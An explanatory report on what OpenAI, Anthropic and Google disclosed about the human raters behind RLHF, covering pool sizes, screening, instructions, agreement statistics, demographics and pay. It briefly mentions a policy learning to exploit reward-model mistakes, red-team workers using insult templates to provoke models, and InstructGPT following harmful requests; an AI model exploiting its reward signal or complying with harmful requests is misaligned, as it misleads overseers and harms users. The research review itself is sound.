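# What frontier AI labs have disclosed about their human raters, from InstructGPT to 2026

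## What is a rater pool, and what can a report say about it?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, which produces a program that continues documents, including harmful and biased ones. A second phase, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. For that phase, developers pay people to write example answers and to compare and grade answers, and then train the model on the results. These people are raters; companies also call them labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. A model's rater pool is everyone whose judgments went into its training or evaluation.

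In 2022 the leading AI labs published a good deal about who their raters were, how the labs chose them, and how often the raters agreed with one another. Later reports contain much less. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) says that most model providers rely heavily on human feedback, with little transparency about the process. To judge how much is missing, a reader needs to know what raters do and which facts about them a lab could publish.

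### How human judgments enter a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. The modern practice begins with that model, and textbooks still follow the paper's sequence of steps.

Raters start by writing demonstrations, which are the answers they think a good assistant would give to a set of prompts. The model learns to imitate these answers. Writing them is slow and expensive, and there is seldom one correct answer for qualities such as tone or politeness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

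The next step is therefore comparison, in which a rater sees one prompt with two or more answers and marks the best one. Liu and colleagues cite an example from a public dataset in which someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person preferred the second answer. Many thousands of such records make up the preference data.

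The lab then fits a reward model to these records. This is a second model, which assigns every answer a score, r, and the usual assumption ties scores to choices as follows:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If A leads by two points, it wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities. The scores can hide disagreement among raters. If half the pool strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B, the fitted scores come out about equal, as they would if nobody could tell the answers apart.

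In the last step, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model toward answers that score well. A penalty keeps the model close to the version trained on demonstrations, because it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Raters take no part in this step, but the reward model generalizes from their earlier choices to prompts they never saw. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the same kind of human comparisons. The best-known way to do this is direct preference optimization.

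### Where machines stand in for raters

A model can also make the comparisons, an arrangement called AI feedback, with people contributing at an earlier stage. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, in which people write a set of principles and a language model trained on them supplies the rewards.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and an AI-made one costs one to two cents. They spent equal sums on each kind and trained three small open models on the results. On general helpfulness, AI-made data did as well as human data or better at every budget up to $1,000. Human data overtook the best result from AI-made data for two of the three models, but only once spending on human data reached $13,000. On summarization, it never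 caught up. A language model picked the winners in these tests. On a sample of 100 comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers roughly as often as they agreed with each other. The $1.30 estimate, made in November 2026, still relies on a 2022 Anthropic paper that reported crowdworker costs of at least $60,000.

Verifiable rewards replace preferences with an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the known answer to a math problem or whether a program passes its software tests. The method works only where such a check exists, so it cannot be used to judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

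A lab that trained a model entirely on AI feedback and automatic checks might still employ raters. People grade finished models, which is mainly how Ouyang and colleagues evaluated theirs. People also red-team models, trying to provoke harmful behavior so that the lab can find it before the public does. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) says that red-teaming exercises, evaluation benchmarks and safety classifiers all rely on human feedback.

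### The nine disclosure items

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 facts to report about annotators in academic work on language technology. The nine disclosure items below cover much of the same information, adapted to labs that train and sell models.

| Disclosure item | What a lab would state | What a reader could judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool size | The number of people | Whether a handful of tastes shaped the model |
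| Recruitment channel or vendor | An online platform, direct contracts, or a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages raters for a lab) | Who could have joined, and who employs them |
| Screening | The entry tests and the standard for passing | What kind of judgment the lab selected for |
| Instructions | The guidelines, including which goal wins in a conflict | Whether raters gave their own preferences or applied the lab's rules |
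| Agreement | How often two people gave the same judgment, and by what measure | How consistent the training signal is |
| Demographics | Age, gender, country, language, education | Whose preferences the data hold |
| Pay | The rate per hour or per task | Working conditions, and any incentive to hurry |
| Spread of the work | Labels per item, and the share done by the busiest raters | Whether the stated pool size means much |
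| Task of each group | Who wrote, who compared, who graded, who red-teamed | Which people the other eight facts describe |

Labs seldom discuss how the work was divided among raters, but an uneven split can make the size of the pool misleading. If 20 people in a pool of 1,000 did 80% of the comparisons, the model would have learned mostly from those 20.

How much each fact matters depends on what the lab wants from its raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. If raters extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, readers most need to know how the raters were instructed and screened. If raters supply evidence, for instance about whether an answer is true, their expertise matters most. If raters have some authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, readers need their demographics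 and the recruitment method to assess that claim. Coyne finds that published justifications for these design choices are often partial or missing.

Academic authors also leave out details about their raters, and a fair standard for the labs has to allow for that. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, checked against human readers, to extract what 1,603 conference papers from 2018 to 2025 stated about 2,667 rating tasks. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks and gave the number of items rated for 86.0%. They mentioned released guidelines for only 34.1%, raters' language proficiency for 24.0% and raters' training for 18.7%. They gave less detail when people evaluated models than when people built datasets. The search favored papers that mention human annotation prominently, so the true rates are probably lower.

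### Two measures of agreement, and two kinds

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two people give the same judgment. It is easy to read and easy to overrate, since two people who guess will sometimes match. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the usual correction:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The numerator is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

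Suppose two raters each choose between two answers and agree on 73% of the pairs. If both chose at random, they would agree 50% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance is therefore (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, or a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With a third option, such as a tie, and all three equally likely, chance agreement falls to one third and the same 73% gives a corrected figure of 0.60. An agreement percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of options.

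Chance agreement also depends on how often raters choose each option. Artstein and Poesio describe a case in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people who guessed in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so 90% agreement would be worse than chance. When raters compare two answers, 50% is a sensible assumption for chance agreement if the lab shuffles the order of the answers. Researchers who do not want to assume this estimate chance agreement from how often each rater chose each option. Cohen's kappa is the best-known coefficient that does so.

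Banerjee and colleagues reported both raw agreement and kappa. Two of the researchers agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons, a kappa of 0.58, but on only 60% of summaries, a kappa of 0.21. Two AI judges agreed on 84% of helpfulness comparisons, but their kappa was only 0.44. These figures imply that the AI judges would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance, which happens when one side wins most of the comparisons.

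A report can give two kinds of agreement figure. Rater–rater agreement measures how consistent the pool is. Rater–researcher agreement, which labs measure against "gold" labels written by their own staff, shows how well the pool reproduces the lab's view. Screening links the two, because a lab that admits only people who match its researchers turns away many who would have dissented, and can then expect its raters to agree with one another more often. Neither figure proves that the judgments are right, because, as Artstein and Poesio note, two observers can share a prejudice. Coyne adds that high agreement is not even desirable when raters are supposed to represent a varied public.

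Many authors give neither. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of their methodology sections contained no statistics on agreement between raters.

### Do different raters prefer different answers?

The makeup of a rater pool matters mainly when different groups of people prefer different answers. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested whether they do with 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, whom they sorted into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns, and then chose the better model or declared a tie. The study compared 28 language models and used a statistical model to separate the effects of age, ethnicity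 and political affiliation, since each person belongs to a group of every kind.

Model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best, but a lab that had asked only Americans aged 18 to 34 would have ranked Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, first. Britons aged 55 and over ranked Magistral Medium tenth.

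A shift of 2.8 places out of 28 is moderate, and part of it is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a few votes could reorder them. But the same noise would also inflate the figures for politics and ethnicity, which were about half as large, so the effect of age looks real. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in the value of carefully chosen samples. They have released the data.

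Differences between raters may not fully carry over to the trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany score answers on several qualities. Men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, but models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on everyone's individual ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times as much. The way disagreement was handled made a larger difference than gender, since replacing the individual ratings with a majority vote shrank that reduction to 0.158. It is therefore useful to know how many labels each item received and what the lab did when they conflicted.

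Some studies find that raters' demographic group has little or no effect on their judgments. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, with ten judging each item, and found that the tendency to favor a given trait was consistent across demographic groups. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people preferred the safer of two answers 66.8% of the time; some language groups departed from that, but location, language and experience had no significant effect overall. Averages like these can hide wide variation between individuals. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to everyday prompts, and found people with sharply different values in every country. Rater demographics therefore give some information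 about whose preferences a model learned, more for some questions than for others, but they cannot replace figures on how much raters agree.

### Where to look, and what counts as silence

Labs publish facts about raters mainly in technical reports and system cards. A technical report is the lab's own account of how it built a model and how well the model performs, so it is the natural place to describe the people behind the training data. A system card, or model card, accompanies a release and focuses on evaluations and safety. Readers would expect it to cover the people who graded or red-teamed the finished model, so omitting those who supplied preference data matters less. The omission matters more when the lab publishes a system card but no technical report, because the facts then have no other obvious place to appear.

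A report counts as silent on a disclosure item only if a search of its full text and appendices for eight terms (labeler, rater, annotator, contractor, crowdworker, vendor, human feedback and human data) finds nothing about that item. A lab that writes only that it trained a model with human feedback has disclosed the method but none of the nine items.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues decline to treat missing reporting as evidence that a practice was absent, and the same caution applies to the labs' disclosures. A company that pays raters has payment records or can get them from its vendor, and it may well have measured agreement between its raters every week without publishing any figures.

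## What did OpenAI report about the people who labeled data for InstructGPT?

OpenAI had already published a fairly full account of a rater pool two years before InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using human comparisons between pairs of summaries. They hired raters through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and through two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They gave new raters paid training and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

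An appendix gives demographics from an optional, anonymous survey that 21 raters answered. About 62% were women, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. The researchers said they published the table because they expected later models to take on tasks where people disagree about good behavior, and they thought the raters for such tasks should include members of the groups that a model affects.

Stiennon and colleagues reported that, on one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. When three raters judged the same pair, their most common answer matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. OpenAI still collected only one label for most comparisons because it wanted as many comparisons as possible. It publicly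 released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

InstructGPT, from March 2022, applied the same method to a much wider range of requests. Customers asked for stories, advertisements, advice, translations and answers to factual questions, and some requests involved sensitive subjects. Raters can disagree far more about such answers than about a summary of a Reddit post.

### How did OpenAI choose its raters?

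Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They kept the team small to stay in close contact with raters who did the work full time, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They also thanked the raters by name, in a list of 40 entries with one repeat. Six of the names also appear in the acknowledgments of the 2020 paper, so some of the raters probably had experience with the method.

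Candidates for the training team took a screening test with four parts:

- They marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had marked the same items and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
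- They wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
- They stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking tests and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. These were soft cutoffs, and the researchers used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymized results.

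OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. Most of the screening measured how closely candidates matched OpenAI's own staff. Only the question about cultural groups addressed the team's breadth, and it relied on candidates' self-assessment. The researchers explain that they could not legally hire by demographic criteria. In Coyne's terms, a test like this is better for choosing raters who extend the designers' judgment than raters who represent the public. The researchers do not report how many candidates they tested, so readers cannot tell how selective the screening was.

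### What did the raters do, and under which instructions?

The same team of raters wrote prompts and demonstrations, ranked model answers and graded the finished models. Raters had to write prompts because OpenAI's customers rarely sent direct instructions to its earlier model, GPT-3, which had not learned to follow them. Raters wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts (89%) in the demonstration training set. That share somewhat overstates their effort, since the researchers produced many of those prompts by recombining examples from the same instruction. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts in the comparison data.

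To collect comparisons quickly, OpenAI asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor because of cost. The reward model therefore learned from one person's ranking for most prompts.

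The researchers do not report how evenly they divided the work. If 40 people had split the 33,207 training prompts evenly, each would have handled about 830 prompts, or roughly 5,000 to 30,000 pairs.

OpenAI changed its instructions to raters during the project. While they were producing training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers say they really cared about those two qualities, but postponed training the model to refuse requests because that would have required difficult design decisions. The resulting model usually did what a user asked even when that could cause harm, which the researchers describe as perhaps its greatest limitation.

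The appendix reprints a long excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations. OpenAI told raters to normally prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could choose a more helpful one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and unrelated to high-stakes matters such as therapy or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. For the training phase, when raters produced the data that shaped the model, OpenAI published only a short description of the priorities raters were given.

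Even that limited disclosure helps explain the model's behavior. OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty, and the finished model hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect that raters favored cautious answers and that the reward model learned to favor them too. Without knowing the instruction, an outsider might have attributed the hedging to the raters' own preferences.

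### How often did the raters agree?

Ouyang and colleagues report that the training raters agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. They also hired a held-out group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. These raters agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The researchers call both rates quite high for such a complex task, and both exceed the figure Anthropic reported for its raters the same year.

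The InstructGPT paper cites as a benchmark the 73 ± 4% agreement among researchers in the 2020 project. The comparison is loose because the 2020 figure describes a narrower task and the two papers report different kinds of margins. Those in the InstructGPT paper are 95% confidence intervals, while those in the 2020 paper are single standard errors, which are about half as wide. With a 95% confidence interval, the 2020 figure would run from about 65% to 81%.

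If chance agreement was 50%, the corrected figures are 0.45 for the training raters and 0.55 for the held-out raters. But OpenAI encouraged raters to mark ties between answers of similar quality, and the InstructGPT researchers do not explain how they counted ties when they measured agreement. When OpenAI measured agreement between raters and researchers in the 2020 project, it left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. The InstructGPT researchers also do not report how many items had more than one rater, and agreement can only be measured on those items.

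The unscreened group agreed with each other more often, which is odd because screening for agreement with the researchers should have had the opposite effect. The 4.7-point gap is too large for the stated margins of error to explain, and Ouyang and colleagues give no reason for it.

One group may have judged harder comparisons than the other. Held-out raters graded finished models, some much better than others, whereas most of the training comparisons were between answers from models trained on demonstrations, and those answers were probably closer in quality. In the 2020 project, agreement among researchers rose from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. The held-out group may also have been small or unusually alike, but the researchers report neither its size nor its demographics. We therefore can't tell from the two figures whether screening made the raters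 more consistent.

### What could a reader check with the held-out raters?

OpenAI needed a second group because the training raters were also its main judges. The training raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, 85 ± 3% of the time. But OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please these same people, so it was unclear whether anyone else would like its answers.

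The held-out raters compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the largest model trained on demonstrations alone. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. This is good evidence that the improvement did not depend on the tastes of 40 people, but weaker evidence about the general public, because the new raters were recruited through the same two companies. The test also compared models that differed greatly in quality. People who agree that InstructGPT follows instructions better than GPT-3 might still disagree about how either should answer a question on abortion. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and ask for more work on broader groups of users and on cases where people disagree.

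They also tested the reward model directly. They divided the training raters into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data, trained a reward model on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until every group had served as the test group. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and the choices of the group they had never seen with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy. (An appendix attaches the two numbers to the opposite cases, apparently by mistake.)

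The drop is small. Guessing would be right half the time, so the reward model lost about one eighth of its advantage over guessing when it predicted the choices of new raters. Its accuracy on them was only three points below the rate at which two training raters agreed, which suggests that it did almost as well as another rater would have. If the reward model had mostly learned one group's peculiar tastes, its accuracy should have fallen much further on the other raters.

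However, the method cannot detect a preference that all the raters shared. All five groups had passed the same screening and worked under the same instructions. If every rater liked long answers, a reward model trained on any four groups would learn to favor long answers and predict the fifth group well.

### What does the demographics table show?

OpenAI again sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 responded. With so few respondents, the percentages in the table can easily mislead, so it helps to convert them back to counts.

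The labelers who gave a nationality were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with seven other nationalities at 5% each. The nationality and gender figures both fit 18 answers best, so one of the 19 respondents probably skipped each question. (One person in 18 is 5.6%, which the table gives as 5%.) If the pool had exactly 40 labelers, 22 of them gave no nationality, so the number of Filipinos in the pool could be anywhere from 4, if none of those 22 was Filipino, to 26, if all of them were.

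| Nationality | Share in the table | Answers out of 18 | Possible share of a pool of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 22% | 4 | 10% to 65% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% | 4 | 10% to 65% |
| American | 17% | 3 | 7.5% to 62.5% |
| Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean | 5% each | 1 each | 2.5% to 57.5% each |

The extremes are unlikely. If the 18 people were a random sample of the pool, a 95% confidence interval for the Filipino share would run from 10% to 40%. But they chose to answer, and people who enjoyed the job or had spare time may have been more willing to. Even within the narrower range, Filipinos could have been a small minority or by far the largest group.

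Ouyang and colleagues write that their raters mostly come from the United States or Southeast Asia, but Americans and Filipinos account for only 7 of the 18 answers about nationality in the table (39%). They probably counted Bangladeshis and Indians, who are South Asian, as Southeast Asian, which brings the total to 12 of 18 (67%). The table's list of ethnicities has no entry for South Asians, and 10 of the 19 respondents identified as Southeast Asian, although only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality. Elsewhere the researchers refer to where raters live, which could differ from their nationality, but they publish no figures on residence.

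The 19 respondents were also mostly young and well educated. Fourteen were under 35, and 17 had a university degree, including seven with a master's. Nobody was 65 or older. Given the age differences that Petrova and colleagues found, the lack of older raters may have mattered more than the mix of nationalities, though the table is not enough to tell whether it did.

### "Who are we aligning to?"

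In their discussion, Ouyang and colleagues note that other authors often write about aligning models with "human preferences" or "human values". They make the narrower claim that their own method fitted the model to the preferences of a particular set of people, who were doing a paid job under a particular employer's instructions.

OpenAI reported that its raters, researchers and customers all influenced the model. The raters wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, and they disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled hard cases in a chat room, so the model partly reflects their preferences and, through them, OpenAI's. Customers influenced what the model was trained on, since most of the comparison data began with their prompts. Their interests can conflict with those of their users. For example, a company might want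 a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees. This tilted the group toward people in the company's social and professional networks.

The researchers do not claim that they, the raters or the customers were the right people to decide how a model should behave. They say that no single model can satisfy everyone, and that following the average opinion may be wrong when an answer mainly affects a minority, in which case they would consider giving more weight to raters from that minority. They also suggest building models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, although someone would still have to decide which groups to include.

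OpenAI's own data collection would have made some of these remedies difficult. It could not weight raters by group because its survey was anonymous and half the pool had not answered it. It also could not see where raters disagreed on most comparisons, because each had only one label. The researchers write that labeling items several times would help identify such disagreement. Still, the section helps readers judge any claim that the model represents anyone, because it identifies whose preferences were used and explains how those people became involved.

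### What did OpenAI leave out?

The largest omission is pay. Ouyang and colleagues give no hourly rate, rate per task or total. In a satisfaction survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair and two were neutral. All 19 found the instructions clear and were glad to have done the work, though six found it repetitive. These answers are encouraging, but the company that provided the work also ran the survey, and about half the raters did not reply. Raters in Bangladesh and the United States might also consider very different wages fair.

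Later in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues presented a shorter version of the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and completed a checklist on research practice. They answered no when asked whether they had included the estimated hourly wage and the total amount paid to participants, adding that they had provided plenty of other information about the raters. They also answered no, without comment, when asked whether they had described risks to participants and any approval by an ethics board. That question was relevant because the job involved reading and flagging sexual and violent text.

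The technology news site TechSpot quoted Alexej Savreux, a contractor in Kansas City who helped improve ChatGPT, on the appeal of earning $15 an hour. The InstructGPT paper thanks a rater with the same name. However, the rate applies to work on a later product and doesn't show what OpenAI paid raters in other countries.

The InstructGPT paper also omits how many raters came from each vendor and how often working raters agreed with the researchers. The 75% cutoff applied only to candidates, whereas the 2020 paper gave the agreement rate for raters on the job.

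The conference version moved the section "Who are we aligning to?" from the main text to an appendix, and its limitations section no longer mentions that most comparisons were each labeled by only one person. Conference page limits probably explain both changes, but readers of the main text alone will miss two of the most useful disclosures. Ouyang and colleagues also confirmed on the checklist that they had not released the data needed to reproduce their main results. Outsiders can study labelers' individual judgments from OpenAI's 2020 summarization work, but for InstructGPT they have only the totals OpenAI chose to publish.

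## What did Anthropic and Google report about their raters in 2022?

Between January and September 2022, Anthropic and two labs owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, published four papers on training conversational models with human judgments. All four include information about the people who made those judgments.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described Google's family of models for open-ended conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) described Anthropic's first assistant. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, August 2022) described how Anthropic paid people to provoke its models into harmful answers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented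 Sparrow, a DeepMind model that searches the web and quotes evidence for its answers. DeepMind merged with Google's in-house AI lab in 2023, and the combined lab built Gemini, so the LaMDA and Sparrow papers are the natural baseline for comparison with Gemini's reports.

The raters' tasks varied by project. At Anthropic, workers chatted with a model that offered two answers at every turn. They picked the better answer on helpfulness tasks and the more harmful one on red-teaming tasks. Sparrow's raters either chose the best of several possible replies or tried to make the model break a particular rule. LaMDA's raters judged answers one at a time, marking whether each was sensible, specific, interesting or unsafe. Google then trained the model to predict those ratings and used the predictions to filter and rank its answers.

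### Who did the work?

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic started with Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and invited US workers who held the site's "Master" qualification. They also tried the general and international MTurk population and found the data considerably worse, though they judged this from spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

About 20 people were producing about 80% of the data, so the researchers focused on evaluating them instead of everyone who signed up, and drew up a list of "select" workers whom they kept employing. They also hired people through Upwork. The select group eventually numbered about 30, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork, and received the high-priority tasks. A second group of MTurk workers worked less regularly, mostly on red-teaming.

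The project collected about 162,000 comparisons. If 20 people made 80% of them, they averaged about 6,500 each. Within the select group, the MTurk half usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons. Bai and colleagues explain that these workers opted in to more tasks and that payment per task encouraged quick conversations. Most of the select group's data therefore reflected the preferences of perhaps 15 people. OpenAI published nothing similar about how InstructGPT's raters divided their work.

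The red team was larger. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through MTurk and 17 through Upwork, who carried out 38,961 attacks, each of them a conversation. About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. Some workers saved effort by using templates, such as a request for an insulting term that starts with a given letter and refers to a given group. The main results held when the researchers adjusted statistically for each worker's skill, which supports their conclusions about which models were easiest to attack but doesn't make the released data more varied.

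Google employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers, all in the United States, tested LaMDA against Google's safety rules to produce its safety data. Thoppilan and colleagues say they paid special attention to finding a representative set of voices.

DeepMind recruited Sparrow's raters through an online crowdsourcing platform and accepted only native English speakers who lived in the United Kingdom and had at least an undergraduate degree. Glaese and colleagues do not name the platform in their description of the raters.

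### How did the labs select and check their raters?

OpenAI had screened candidate raters for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose not to do this. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of the model's answers. Because writing was quick to assess, they spot-checked conversations for sophistication and variety, and banned a small number of people whose work was very poor. They hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as good a use of money as a smaller one with intensive checks.

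They also explain why the usual checks failed. Researchers normally mix items they have labeled themselves into everyone's work and score each rater by agreement with those labels and with other raters. This requires many people to judge the same items, but Anthropic's workers each judged answers in conversations they had started themselves.

Anthropic tried having workers review one another's conversations, but found that agreement between the original worker and the reviewer was a poor guide to quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, the better answer became harder to pick, so workers who took on difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. Screening workers by agreement would have penalized some of the people Anthropic most wanted to keep. Anthropic was also updating its models frequently, which kept changing how hard the choices were.

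Next, the researchers considered scoring workers on how well they reviewed other people's conversations, but these scores matched the researchers' own spot-checks poorly. The workers who wrote the best conversations did not reliably score well as reviewers. This is only weak evidence against the theory that good writers make good judges, because the review scores were noisy.

The labels were still good enough to train on. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it picked the intended answer 86% of the time. Over many thousands of comparisons, workers' random mistakes tend to cancel out, but not the mistakes that most of them share. The reward model's few confident errors were all failures of honesty. In the worst one, an answer that admitted ignorance scored far below a fluent explanation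 of US presidential elections that put the number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The researchers suggest that the model may have misjudged human-written answers like this explanation because it had trained only on answers written by models.

DeepMind checked whether raters understood the task. Before starting, raters practiced on five to ten examples written by the researchers and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each. Glaese and colleagues also inserted test items with a clear correct answer and used data only from raters who got at least 75% of them right. OpenAI's 75% cutoff for InstructGPT candidates applied to questions on which reasonable people can differ, so DeepMind's test was better at removing careless raters without removing those with different opinions.

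### What did the labs tell raters to prefer?

Bai and colleagues say they largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, but the instructions they reprint are fairly directive. Anthropic told workers to check facts, distrust links and statistics, and never reward an answer in which the model claimed to have a human life. It also wanted them to favor appropriate humility and polite refusals of highly inappropriate requests.

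In one worked example, about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, an exact price was a terrible answer because the model could not know it. A good answer admitted this and estimated a few hundred dollars. Researchers also discussed difficult cases with select workers every day in a chat channel. The preference data therefore reflect Anthropic's views about honesty as well as the workers' tastes. The researchers did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

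Even so, Anthropic disclosed more on this point than OpenAI did for InstructGPT, because it reprinted instructions given to the raters who produced its training data.

Google gave LaMDA's raters less discretion over safety. Thoppilan and colleagues include a long list of things the model should never do, based on the company's published AI principles. The list covers financial advice, medical claims, slurs and statements for or against a political party. Raters judged whether an answer did any of these things. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the list for American society and that no single list can suit every culture.

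Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind split good behavior into 23 short rules, such as a ban on threatening statements, and tested whether specific rules made raters more consistent. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Two raters independently judged each conversation against each specific rule and against a general rule that the model should not say anything harmful.

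They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) when raters judged whether the model had broken any specific harm rule, and 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) when they judged whether it had broken the general rule. The intervals do not overlap. Vague instructions thus produced more disagreement about the same conversations, and Anthropic's decision to leave "harmful" undefined probably had a similar effect on its data.

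### Were Anthropic's raters less consistent than OpenAI's?

Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, a rate they call poor by comparison with OpenAI's two projects. The InstructGPT figure of about 73% is the rate at which OpenAI's raters agreed with one another, so the two figures cannot show that Anthropic's raters were less consistent.

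Raters can agree with one another and still disagree with the lab. If nearly all of Anthropic's workers preferred long answers and its researchers preferred short ones, the workers would agree with one another far more than 63% of the time. Raters can also agree with researchers more often than with one another. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, those rates were 77% and 72%.

That 77% is the closest OpenAI counterpart to Anthropic's 63%. The 14-point gap is large, probably in part because OpenAI screened its raters for agreement. OpenAI's raters also judged short summaries, while Anthropic's held open-ended conversations on any topic.

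The 63% figure is also imprecise. It is based on about 320 comparisons, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 68% if they were a random sample. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was poor, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The sample may have contained unusually hard choices.

The figure may also be low because the worker knew what he or she had wanted from the model, while a researcher saw only the text. The red-teaming study offers some support for this, since people who only read a conversation agreed with one another slightly more than they did with the attacker. Ganguli and colleagues asked three people to review each of 1,000 attacks and rate its success. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a coefficient for more than two raters. When they reduced the ratings to success or failure,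 kappa was 0.55 for the three reviewers alone and 0.49 with the original attacker's rating included. On the full five-point scale, with the attacker included, it was only 0.32.

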